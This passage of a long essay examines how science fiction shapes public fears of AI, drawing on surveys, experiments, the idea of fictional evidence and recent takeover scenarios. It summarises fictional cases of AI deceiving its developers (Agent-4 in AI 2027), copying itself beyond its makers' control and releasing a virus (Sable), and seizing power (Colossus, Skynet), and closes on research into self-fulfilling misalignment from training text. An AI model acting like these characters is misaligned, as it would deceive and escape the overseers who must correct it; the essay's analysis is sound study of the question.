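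| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant and replace them | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Provide smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
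| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Over-reliance tops the list, but the researchers admit that the statement about it was flawed. It combined over-reliance with the replacement of humans in "jobs, relationships and socialising". They had meant it to be mainly about work, and relationships belonged with the statement about preferring AI to human company. People who feared losing their jobs or being lonely could therefore have scored it as a concern without worrying about dependence.

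The statement about power was vague in a different way. "More powerful than us" could mean that computers revolt, that people hand control to them, or just that computers do arithmetic faster. Also, because the survey used a single scale, people who were both excited and concerned ended up in the middle and appear in neither column.

Even so, the answers support one of Cave and Dihal's claims about the stories, that each hope carries its own danger. The researchers meant the perfect friend and the smarter weapons as hopes, but each worried more people than it excited.

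Most respondents, 61.8 per cent, disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some thought nobody could stop it ("that shit's out of the bottle now"), and others thought nobody cared about their opinion ("Who is going to ask me?"). They complained about companies, scientists and politicians. They felt they lacked control over the people who build AI, and they could have felt the same about other large projects, such as a new motorway.

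### Where opinion stands now

The best source for more recent British opinion is *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey the Ada Lovelace Institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. For each of eight uses of AI, a representative sample of 3,513 UK residents ticked their concerns on a list. Between 57 and 64 per cent ticked over-reliance for AI that reads cancer scans, assesses welfare claims, predicts whether people will repay a loan or recognises faces for the police.

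Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) analyse the same answers in *BSA 42* and give the exact wording used for the police, that AI would "cause the police to rely too heavily on it rather than their professional judgements". This worry is more about deference than dependence, because it concerns officers who stop judging for themselves.

Chatbots raise a worry closer to Forster's. For large language models such as ChatGPT, 66 per cent of respondents chose the loss of problem-solving and critical-thinking skills as a concern, compared with 50 per cent for biased content and 47 per cent for harmful content.

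But people who worry about relying on a machine may still want it. In the same survey, 91 per cent thought facial recognition in policing was beneficial, and 86 per cent thought the same of AI that reads cancer scans. Many of these respondents seem to want to keep the machine and supervise it, whereas characters in fiction who notice the danger usually want to get rid of it. Laws and regulations would make 72 per cent more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent two years earlier, and a way to appeal against its decisions would reassure 65 per cent. The share worried about AI in welfare decisions also rose over that period, from 44 to 59 per cent, although the two samples differed somewhat in composition.

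The survey also asked about a mild form of machine rule, and 63 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives. After the researchers explained that such systems often aim to be faster and more accurate than a human but can't always explain a decision, only 8 per cent thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation. Asimov's Machines, which manage the world economy well and refuse to explain their errors, would have had few supporters in Britain. Survey answers have no consequences for respondents, though, and some of the people who insisted on explanations might still accept a correct cancer diagnosis without one.

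The direction in which political outlook shifts people's views depends on what the machine is for. Sippy and her colleagues scored each person from −3 to +3 by subtracting their level of concern from the benefit they saw. For facial recognition in policing, the third of respondents with the most authoritarian views averaged 1.6, and the most libertarian third averaged 0.7. For driverless cars the order was reversed, with the authoritarian third at −0.9 and the libertarian third at −0.4. This fits better with the idea that people also judge who will use the machine, and on whom, since a general fear of machines wouldn't produce the reversal.

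#### Extinction and loss of control

None of these British questions asked about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that in various polls around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share has held steady. It also cites research in which the public considers a catastrophe unlikely. The two findings are compatible, since people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. But the concern is not very pressing. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

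Trippenbach and his co-authors also tested which warnings would make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score. Existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, but last or second to last in most other groups.

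This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure how strong any of them is. If everyone in the sample were terrified of extinction but slightly more worried about their children, extinction would still rank low. The researchers also tested only three of the many ways to describe the end of the world, and didn't check whether respondents later signed anything. They want campaigners to talk about everyday harms, so the result suits their argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

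They explain it partly by people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. *The Day After* looks like a counterexample, since it frightened its audience about a kind of war that had never happened. They answer that millions of people in 1983 could still remember bombed cities, whereas nobody remembers an AI takeover. If they are right, it will be harder for a film-maker to do for AI what *The Day After* did for nuclear weapons.

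AI researchers don't put extinction first either. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked for their single biggest worry. Malicious use came first, with just under 11 per cent, while 4 per cent named alignment and control and 3 per cent named existential risk. One respondent was not worried about an AI gone rogue like HAL or Skynet, as opposed to people using much stupider AI for their own benefit. Fewer than one in ten of the researchers invited took part, and because the question allowed only one answer, the 3 per cent excludes anyone who put extinction second.

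Survey answers about AI depend heavily on whether the question mentions the danger. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 Americans in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Only 56 of them, about 3 per cent, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. Almost half said something general, such as "robots" or "computers". By contrast, 60 per cent say they are concerned when a pollster brings up loss of control. The gap is partly due to the surveys' different dates, but much of it must come from the question. Most people seem to recognise a fear of machine rule when somebody mentions it, but seldom think of it otherwise.

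The newest of these surveys is from October 2025, and opinion may well have moved since then.

### Do frightening stories make people afraid?

People who watch a lot of science fiction might be more hostile to AI even if no film had ever changed anyone's mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 400 are wary of new technology by temperament. Half of the wary people watch a lot of science fiction, compared with a quarter of the others. Regardless of how much they watch, 70 per cent of the wary people and 30 per cent of the others would like to ban some kind of AI. The ban would then have the support of 53 per cent of the heavy viewers and 42 per cent of everyone else. This 11-point gap comes entirely from temperament, which makes people more likely both to watch the films and to support the ban.

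The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter faced this problem in a 2018 study of autonomous weapons, which they summarised for Good Authority. Campaigners against these weapons call them "killer robots", and critics accuse the campaigners of scaring the public with science fiction. Young and Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about the weapons and about which films and series they had seen. Half answered the questions about films first, which was meant to make them think of killer robots. Neither this reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

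The most devoted science fiction viewers, however, opposed the weapons more than other people did, and their opposition was stronger still if they had just been reminded of the films. Shared taste could explain the first finding but not easily the second, because the researchers decided who got the reminder. But the reminder may only have brought to mind an opinion people already held, and it affected a small part of the population. When people explained why they opposed the weapons, they mostly gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

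In a 2021 experiment, James Bingaman and colleagues showed some participants pictures of menacing film machines, such as Skynet and the Marvel villain Ultron, and showed others pictures of friendly helper robots. They paired the pictures with framings of AI as either a source of social progress or a Pandora's box. According to Brewer and colleagues, support for AI was lowest among people who got the menacing picture with the Pandora's box framing, and highest among those who got the friendly picture with the progress framing. Because the experimenters chose what people saw, participants' taste in films is not a good explanation for the difference. The experiment is decent evidence that a frightening picture can reinforce a frightening argument for a few minutes, but weak evidence of how people feel a month after watching a film.

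Fiction can also make machines less frightening. In a field experiment that Martina Mara and Markus Appel published in 2015, people who read a science fiction story before meeting a humanlike robot found it less eerie than people who read a factual leaflet or nothing. The experiment used a written story rather than a film, and eeriness differs from fear of a takeover, but the result is some evidence against the view that science fiction simply makes people fear robots.

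Brewer and his colleagues came closer to measuring a lasting effect. In September and October 2020, about six months after the first interview, they went back to 1,205 of their respondents and measured support for AI again on a five-point scale. Frequent viewers of science fiction had not become more hostile to AI, as they should have if the genre turned people against it. For each step up in how often people watched science fiction, support changed by 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.03. That is indistinguishable from no effect and makes a large one unlikely.

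The results changed somewhat when the researchers looked at combinations of habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans were more favourable to AI than people who hardly watched any, with predicted scores of 2.89 and 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 4. But among science fiction fans, those who often talked about technology with friends and family scored only 1.77, compared with 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and his co-authors suggest that the news, which was more often positive than negative about AI, made the menacing films seem exaggerated, while menacing films made better conversation than benign ones. Both are reasonable guesses. Adding these combinations to the analysis raised the share of variation it explained only from 48.5 to 49.3 per cent, so they don't matter much in practice.

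The panel had other weaknesses. The question was about science fiction in general, so someone who watched *Star Trek* every night gave the same answer as someone who watched *The Terminator* every night. The six months also coincided with the start of a pandemic. More seriously, a study of change between March and October can't detect any effect films had before March. A woman who saw *The Terminator* at twelve and has distrusted computers ever since would be counted as not having changed her opinion. The first wave alone partly addresses this problem, since science fiction viewing had no significant relation to support for AI there either.

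Differences between groups give another reason to doubt that the takeover story is a major cause. In the 2019 British survey, 48 per cent of men but only 39 per cent of women had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, and better-off respondents were more likely than poorer ones to have heard this. Yet in the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues used, women and people on low incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects. These groups differ in many other ways, including how much they expect to gain from AI. If the story does frighten people, these other differences must outweigh its effect.

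### Sixty interviews in Budapest

Most earlier researchers had asked whether science fiction makes people afraid of AI. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked whether it also limits the futures that people can imagine. They interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, half between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics or working in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

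The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and then a good one, without considering how likely they were. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. Most surveys confuse what people can imagine with what they expect. A person who describes a robot war in detail may be remembering films rather than predicting a war.

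The students easily imagined bad futures. One young man described everything in flames and people fleeing from robots, then a robot dictatorship with the surviving humans in smaller civilisations. He said he had probably got this from a film whose title he couldn't remember. Many students named *The Terminator*, and others mentioned *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. One woman feared that machines would do everything and leave people sitting at home all day, as in *WALL-E*.

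About a third of the students used a film as shorthand and assumed the interviewer would know the rest. When an interviewer asked one of them about a distant negative future, her whole answer was "Like the Matrix!"

The bad futures reorganised the whole of society and were often set a century or two away, while most of the good ones resembled the present with better appliances. Students hoped for better health care and schools, more security, and robots to do the washing-up. One imagined a house that obeys spoken commands, which people could already buy. Only a few mentioned any hopeful science fiction, and some of what they borrowed came from the pleasant opening of a film in which things later go wrong.

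People can describe bad futures with AI in detail but good ones only vaguely, a difference Vicsek and Pinter call the *AI futures imagination gap*. More than half of the students said that the bad future was easier to talk about. Some who said the opposite seemed to be expressing a wish, since they explained that they tried to be optimistic.

The students expected a milder future than the one they imagined. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Nearly everyone else believed the films contained some truth but exaggerated it. One student said the stories were "terribly amplified". Another said she had first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection didn't think things would happen that way. A few had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more favourable to AI.

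These students mostly used films to describe a danger quickly, and seldom to predict one. Researchers should therefore be careful about how they interpret mentions of science fiction in interviews and surveys. Fifty of the 60 students brought it up without a prompt, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Vicsek and Pinter take this as a sign that people may draw on science fiction more than they realise. That is probably true of their vocabulary, but the mentions are weaker evidence about their opinions, because people can use a story to describe a fear they didn't get from it.

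One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." He and others knew the takeover plot from jokes, friends and the internet. If he is typical, comparing people who watch such films with people who don't will underestimate the films' influence, because both groups have absorbed the plot.

The students in the second wave relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought ChatGPT made the films look more plausible, while others thought it showed how exaggerated they were. The two waves were different groups of 30 people, so part of the change may be due to chance. But it makes sense that people borrow from stories most when they have little experience of their own. Experience gave the students more to say about good futures, but it did not close the gap, because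 most of what they said was still about convenience.

#### Is science fiction to blame for the gap?

Vicsek and Pinter think science fiction is largely the cause of the public's fears about AI. They argue that it supplies many plots and characters for disasters but hardly any for good futures, which leaves people little to build on when they want to describe one. The interviews fit this explanation but can't establish it, because there was no comparison group of students who had grown up without such stories.

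Disaster may be easier to describe than contentment, whatever the subject, because a war has a beginning, sides and a winner, and most days in a contented society are alike. One of the students gave this as his reason, saying that a negative vision has more potential for drama than one where everyone is happy. If he is right, novelists and screenwriters face the same difficulty, which partly explains the shortage of hopeful films. Writers could also be choosing disasters because they are easier to describe, and their stories could then make disasters even easier for audiences to describe.

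The researchers also worry that people who can't picture a good future with AI will find it hard to demand one, and that people who place the dangers two centuries away have little reason to act now. They add that the public may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film. They suggest *backcasting* as a remedy, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. The exercise seems worth trying and needs few resources. But the interviews measured what students could describe, not what they did as citizens, and people have often organised effectively against something without a detailed picture of what should replace it. The sample was also small, young, educated and from one city.

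### How to separate cause from taste

*The Terminator* is so famous that people will probably think of it when asked to imagine the worst. But most of the Budapest students did not expect it to happen, so it would be a mistake to infer from the film's fame that the public does. The public's fear of over-reliance and lost skills closely resembles the stories, but it is too early to conclude that the stories created it. People who can no longer find their way without a satnav could develop that fear without reading Forster.

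A better experiment would assign films to people at random. Researchers could first ask several thousand people about their tastes and their views on AI, as part of a long survey on other subjects so that nobody guesses the purpose. A few weeks later, one group would watch a film about a machine takeover, a second an equally tense film with no AI, and a third a film with a helpful robot. The second group matters because any thriller might leave people anxious for an evening. Random assignment would spread wary and trusting people about evenly across the groups. The researchers would ask everyone about their fears, their expectations and the laws they would support, right after the film and again two months later.

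Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in concern from 45 to 50 per cent. Each group would be larger than the whole sample in Young and Carpenter's study, and the experiment would need to recruit even more people because some would drop out before the second round of questions.

Even a perfect experiment would measure only the effect of one more film on people who already know the story of a robot uprising. If it found no effect, earlier films might still have shaped their fears years before. Researchers would struggle to find adults who have never heard such a story, and it would be hard to justify frightening children for a study.

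Researchers could more easily supply the stories that Vicsek and Pinter believe are missing. They could give half of a group a detailed, hopeful story about AI in a hospital, and the other half an equally long story about something else. A few weeks later, they would ask everyone to imagine a good future for AI in another field, such as city government. If the first half could describe it more fully, the lack of hopeful stories would be a cause of the gap. The researchers could also ask the same people to describe the best and worst futures of something that has inspired few films, such as plumbing. If the worst future was easier to describe than the best by the same margin as for AI, science fiction about AI could not be the main cause.

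## Whether an invented story is evidence about real AI

Even if people fear a machine takeover only because of films, one could still happen. *Fictional evidence* is an invented event that people treat as an observed one. Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, trace the term to a 2003 talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later described the problem in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He had noticed that when he brought up advanced AI, people usually mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

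### An author's choice is not an observation

Yudkowsky begins by saying that a plot needs a fight people can win. He quotes Nick Bostrom, who thought humanity's sudden extinction might be much more probable than a victory over robots.

Even an author who cared only about accuracy would have to choose one course of events, so correcting for the demands of drama would not be enough. A forecaster can say she doesn't know. Yudkowsky parodies a novelist who tries to do the same, whose hero enters an alien spacecraft armed with a titanium sword (30 per cent probability), a crowbar (20 per cent) or a black discus from Stonehenge (45 per cent).

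Naming a film makes dozens of separate guesses look like one. Yudkowsky calls the pods in *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition". One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so narrowing 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities to four takes 98 bits. A person who starts by asking whether AI will put people in pods has skipped the evidence for those 98 bits and is arguing about the last two. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like the film *A.I.*, as if it had to resemble one of them. National Geographic similarly asks whether chatbots are a stepping stone to *Star Trek*'s Data, C-3PO or the Terminator.

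People treat Skynet's attack as a precedent, as if it had happened on another planet, even though few believe that films are prophecies. As Yudkowsky points out, nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the attack. He once treated fiction as a precedent himself. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers would not make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the man had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that the man was fictional.

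He grants that Vinge's choice might be some evidence of what Vinge expected. That is fair, but it makes the novel at best a vague statement of one person's opinion, which Vinge could have given more clearly in a paragraph.

### Why details persuade

Adding a detail to a prediction cannot make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that people will lose control of AI this century. If they add details from *Terminator 2*, the more detailed prediction can be at most 10 per cent likely.

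| Prediction | Chance of the new detail, given the rest | Chance of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | – | 10% |
| The AI is a military system | 20% | 2% |
| It starts a nuclear war | 25% | 0.5% |
| It does so because its operators try to unplug it | 50% | 0.25% |

The last version is the easiest to picture and forty times less likely than the first.

Professional forecasters can also judge a detailed story more likely than a broader event that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group's average estimate was 0.47 per cent, against 0.14 per cent for the first, although the first group's question covered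 a break for any reason, including an invasion of Poland.

The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a danger that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. A story about AI can help in the same way, by showing a reader a route to loss of control that she had missed. She should then raise her estimate for loss of control in general, but still consider the story itself less likely than that.

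### What a story can show

*From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post that mentions Yudkowsky, complains about futurists who dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. Philosophers often reason from invented cases. Nozick, for example, used an imaginary experience machine to test a claim about what people value. He never predicted that anyone would build one, so the fact that no such machine exists is no objection to his argument.

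"With Folded Hands" can serve as the same kind of thought experiment. If an engineer claimed that robots ordered to serve, obey and protect people could never make their owners' lives worse, Williamson's story would refute the claim by describing one possible case in which they do. Readers don't have to trust Williamson that the case is possible, because they can see for themselves that an order to guard people from harm, taken literally, would require taking away a boy's darts.

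A story can also show that a scenario is coherent. In *Colossus*, a government loses control of a computer that does what its makers asked for. Jones makes each step understandable, even to a reader who might have doubted that this could happen. This is weaker evidence than a refutation, though, because audiences also follow plots that make no sense, including many about time travel.

*Argument from fiction* (2007), a post on a sceptic's blog, describes how writers often teach a lesson by having a character obey or disobey it, then rewarding or punishing the character. In Williamson's story, the loss of the darts follows from the wording of the directive, but he chose to make people with nothing to do miserable. He could have given the same robots to a town that enjoyed its leisure. His story is therefore a good argument about badly worded orders but a poor one about idleness, and it doesn't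 help estimate how likely anyone is to build such robots.

### Citing a film and dismissing one

A Greek columnist who has just seen *The Terminator* for the first time finds Cameron's prophecy chillingly accurate in Philenews' *«2029 μ.Χ.»*, because the machine analyses its surroundings in real time, as AI can now do. This is one correct prediction, but to judge Cameron as a forecaster, the columnist would also have to count the failures, such as the time machine.

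People who dismiss a danger because films have shown it are also treating the films as evidence, in this case against the danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, report that the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" associates critics of technology with old stories such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. Studios would probably have made films about robot revolts whether AI was going to be dangerous or harmless. If so, the films are not evidence for either. Similarly, *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly new virus, would have been a bad reason to ignore reports of one in January 2020.

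In 2014, when the AI film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction, and that doing so might be humanity's worst mistake ever. A year later, answering a teacher who was tired of conversations about the Terminator, Hawking said that the real risk was competence, not malice. He gave the example of people who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam without hating ants. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, has complained that the *Terminator* films don't match how researchers build AI systems. He also signed the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These positions are consistent, because a film can be wrong about how a machine works and still be about a real danger.

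Hawking's complaint applies much more to Skynet than to Colossus, which is extremely competent and has no malice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of crediting AI with a humanlike mind.

### Do doomsday stories distract people from present harms?

Some critics worry less that the stories are inaccurate than that they draw attention away from AI's ordinary uses and present risks. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars, who thought that the dominant stories distract and mislead the public. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI, such as gardening, cooking and care for the elderly. The researchers did not test on the public whether the stories have these effects. *Big bang, low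 bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* opens with *Terminator 2* and uses it to introduce a present risk. It cites a CNN investigation, which reported that an American military analyst used a chatbot in spring 2026 to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when an official found the error. Thorne thinks the debate about Skynet deserves attention but depends on several unproven steps, while this danger requires only that people trust a machine that is wrong.

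*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, that tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

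The doomsday headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first experiment, people who had read the headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where those who read them rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

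This is fairly strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't reduce people's other worries. But the participants read headlines, not novels, and answered soon afterwards. The experiments also measured what individuals think, while critics such as Oldenburg and Papyshev are more concerned about governments. A parliamentary committee that spends its only afternoon on superintelligence has no time left for welfare software, even if every member cares about both. The results also don't address the complaint in Nautilus' *Essential Reading in an Era of AI Doomsaying* that talk of doom makes people apathetic, since people could stay just as worried about everything but stop trying to change it.

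### The stories that nobody films

Christopher Noessel, who writes about the technology in science fiction, studied the gap between films and research more systematically. For *Untold AI* (2018), a series of blog posts, he went through films and television series from *Metropolis* (1927) to 2017 and drew about three dozen lessons about AI from them, for example that AI will try to subjugate people. He then condensed manifestos by organisations concerned with AI into a list of recommendations, including that people should be able to correct or unplug an AI without retaliation, that AI should be able to explain its reasoning, that lawmakers should understand it, and that no single group should monopolise it.

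When Noessel matched the two lists, he found lessons that the organisations didn't consider important and recommendations that no screen story had taken up. The neglected recommendations are mostly about building AI well, managing its risks and monitoring it afterwards. He excused film-makers for neglecting one of them, the need for good design tools, because design and research are so hard to film. He was sorry to see fewer stories about bad people using AI for bad ends, a theme that had been strong in the 1960s.

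Noessel also averaged Rotten Tomatoes critics' ratings for each lesson. Stories in which AI diminishes its users averaged 95 per cent, and those in which it tries to eliminate humanity averaged 55 per cent. Some averages rest on very few titles, and good reviews don't guarantee sales, but the figures give writers some reason to think that a film about dependence could succeed. The matching was also Noessel's own judgement, as he acknowledges, and he did it before chatbots were common.

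*Hatred Is Still Attention* (Weston, 2026) adds another neglected future, in which machines far surpass people and remain broadly benign. Weston thinks stories about hostile machines flatter audiences, because a machine that hunts people at least considers them important.

People who know AI mainly from the screen can use Noessel's list of gaps to find subjects they have probably never had reason to think about. Like the films, the list is not a forecast. The lack of a thriller about unexplained decisions does not show that they are harmless, nor does their inclusion in an organisation's manifesto show that they are the greatest danger.

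### From Turing to the newspapers

People have used these stories in serious arguments since the beginning of computer science. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*." His short argument doesn't depend on the novel, which he mentions only to help his listeners picture the conclusion.

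In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer that controls nuclear missiles and nearly starts a world war by playing what he thinks is a game. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983 and, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan, asked his most senior general a few days later whether this could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

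Reagan used the story sensibly by asking people who could find out whether the computers were insecure, rather than treating the film as evidence that they were. The directive also covered little of the plot. It dealt with intruders, while the film's climax depends on a machine that tries to launch the missiles by itself.

Comparisons between real AI and fiction became common again in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, wrote that films about killer AI feel "more real than ever". If recent events are the reason, then those events are evidence about real AI, and the films add a feeling but no further evidence.

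La Nación's *La IA y un libro que anticipó (casi) todo*, from the same month, reports that Coxon's warning reminded many people of *The Terminator*, but describes *Colossus* as a better comparison. Its columnist says that researchers now worry about a machine like Colossus, which pursues a legitimate goal in ways nobody foresaw. This is an excellent explanation of a technical problem for newspaper readers. The headline makes the broader claim that the book anticipated almost everything. Jones did foresee that rivalry between powers would hurry people into trusting machines. But he imagined a single computer inside a mountain, whereas companies now run their AI systems in many data centres and sell access to anyone with a phone.

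CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026) describes a shot of a boy in the crowd during Colossus's speech, wearing a T-shirt with the computer's logo. The writer, Keith Roysdon, compares him to people who embrace AI today. The shot makes it easier to imagine a takeover that has fans, but it isn't evidence about those people.

### Stories by people who study the risk

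An author's knowledge of AI can make only part of a story more trustworthy. Townhall's *What’s the Worst AI Could Do?* (2026) recommends *Carbon Zero*, a novel about an AI that escapes and takes control of other AI systems, partly because its author, Craig Stanfill, has a doctorate in computer science and spent 40 years building AI. His experience is a reason to listen to him about software. But the plot also depends on armed political extremists, a failing power grid and the decay of constitutional protections in America, and he is guessing about those like any other novelist.

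"AI 2027", published online in April 2025, was an attempt to do better. Its writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, who had answered Chiang's essay on companies and AI. It describes, at first almost month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its research until each AI system is building the next. Late in 2027, researchers find signs that the latest system, Agent-4, has been deceiving them, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is only months behind.

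The story has two endings. In one, the company carries on, and later systems win governments' trust and kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds safer systems, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

Much of this differs from the usual plot. The story has no hero, and its climax is a committee meeting. It has two endings. In the first, the machines win by being useful, and by the time anyone might resist, it is far too late. The story also comes with footnotes and separate forecasts of computing power and research speed.

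Only those forecasts could count as evidence, and readers can check them without believing the story about OpenBrain. The story as a whole will almost certainly not happen, because it contains so many dated events, and its authors would agree. AI 2027 also has a misleading title. Its authors thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for the crucial advances, but the midpoint of their forecasts was somewhat later. Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. A politician who remembered only the title might panic in 2027, or conclude in January 2028 that the whole worry had been refuted.

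Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distrusts such visions in general. He uses the term *sociotechnical fictions* for imagined futures that come from inside science and technology and aren't recognised as fiction because they carry the authority of science. He argues that they attract investment and help companies avoid democratic oversight. "AI 2027" fits this only in part, since it is openly a scenario and its authors want more oversight. But his point about authority is good, because a footnote about computer chips can make a reader more confident about a paragraph on Chinese spies.

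Yudkowsky himself published a takeover story in September 2025, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable. Sable copies itself onto computers its makers don't control, gets money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The survivors need Sable's help to find treatments, so they give it more and more computing power. In the end everyone dies. Nobody mounts a serious resistance, because hardly anyone knows there is an enemy.

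By his own standard, the Sable story isn't evidence of anything, and the book doesn't present it as a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the ending but not the route, much as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without being able to track its molecules. They argue for the ending in the chapters before the story. The story answers people who can't see how a computer program without hands could hurt anyone, and one possible route is enough to do that. They also avoid Vinge's difficulty in writing about superior minds by saying that a real superintelligence would probably find a better method than any they could invent.

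The answer works only if the route is possible, and most readers cannot judge whether such a virus could exist. A vivid story may also keep some of them from noticing weak points in the earlier chapters. Yudkowsky warned in 2007 that a two-hour film can distort people's judgement, and there is no obvious reason his own story would not do the same.

But a reader who finds a mistake in the Sable story has not refuted the book either. If a locksmith tells a family that a burglar could get in through the kitchen window, and the window turns out to be painted shut, the family would still have to check the doors to know how safe the house is.

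## What happens when AI systems are trained on these stories

Companies train AI systems on huge collections of text that include stories about AI, so a fictional AI takeover could conceivably influence real systems, even though it is not evidence about them.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to continue text. It will better predict what follows "The computer heard that the crew meant to switch it off, so it" if it has learned that computers in stories usually turn against the crew at this point. In later training, the developer teaches the model to play one character, a helpful assistant. This character is also an AI, and the model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how AIs behave.

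An AI system is *misaligned* if it acts against its developers' intentions. In 2025 the AI researcher Alex Turner used the term *self-fulfilling misalignment* to describe the possibility that text about misaligned AI makes real systems less aligned. Others call it *hyperstition*, a word for a fiction that makes itself come true.

### Four models and 4,174 questions

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reported the first controlled test. It compared four small models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which differed only in what their training text said about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on that text with nearly everything about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and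 well in the other.

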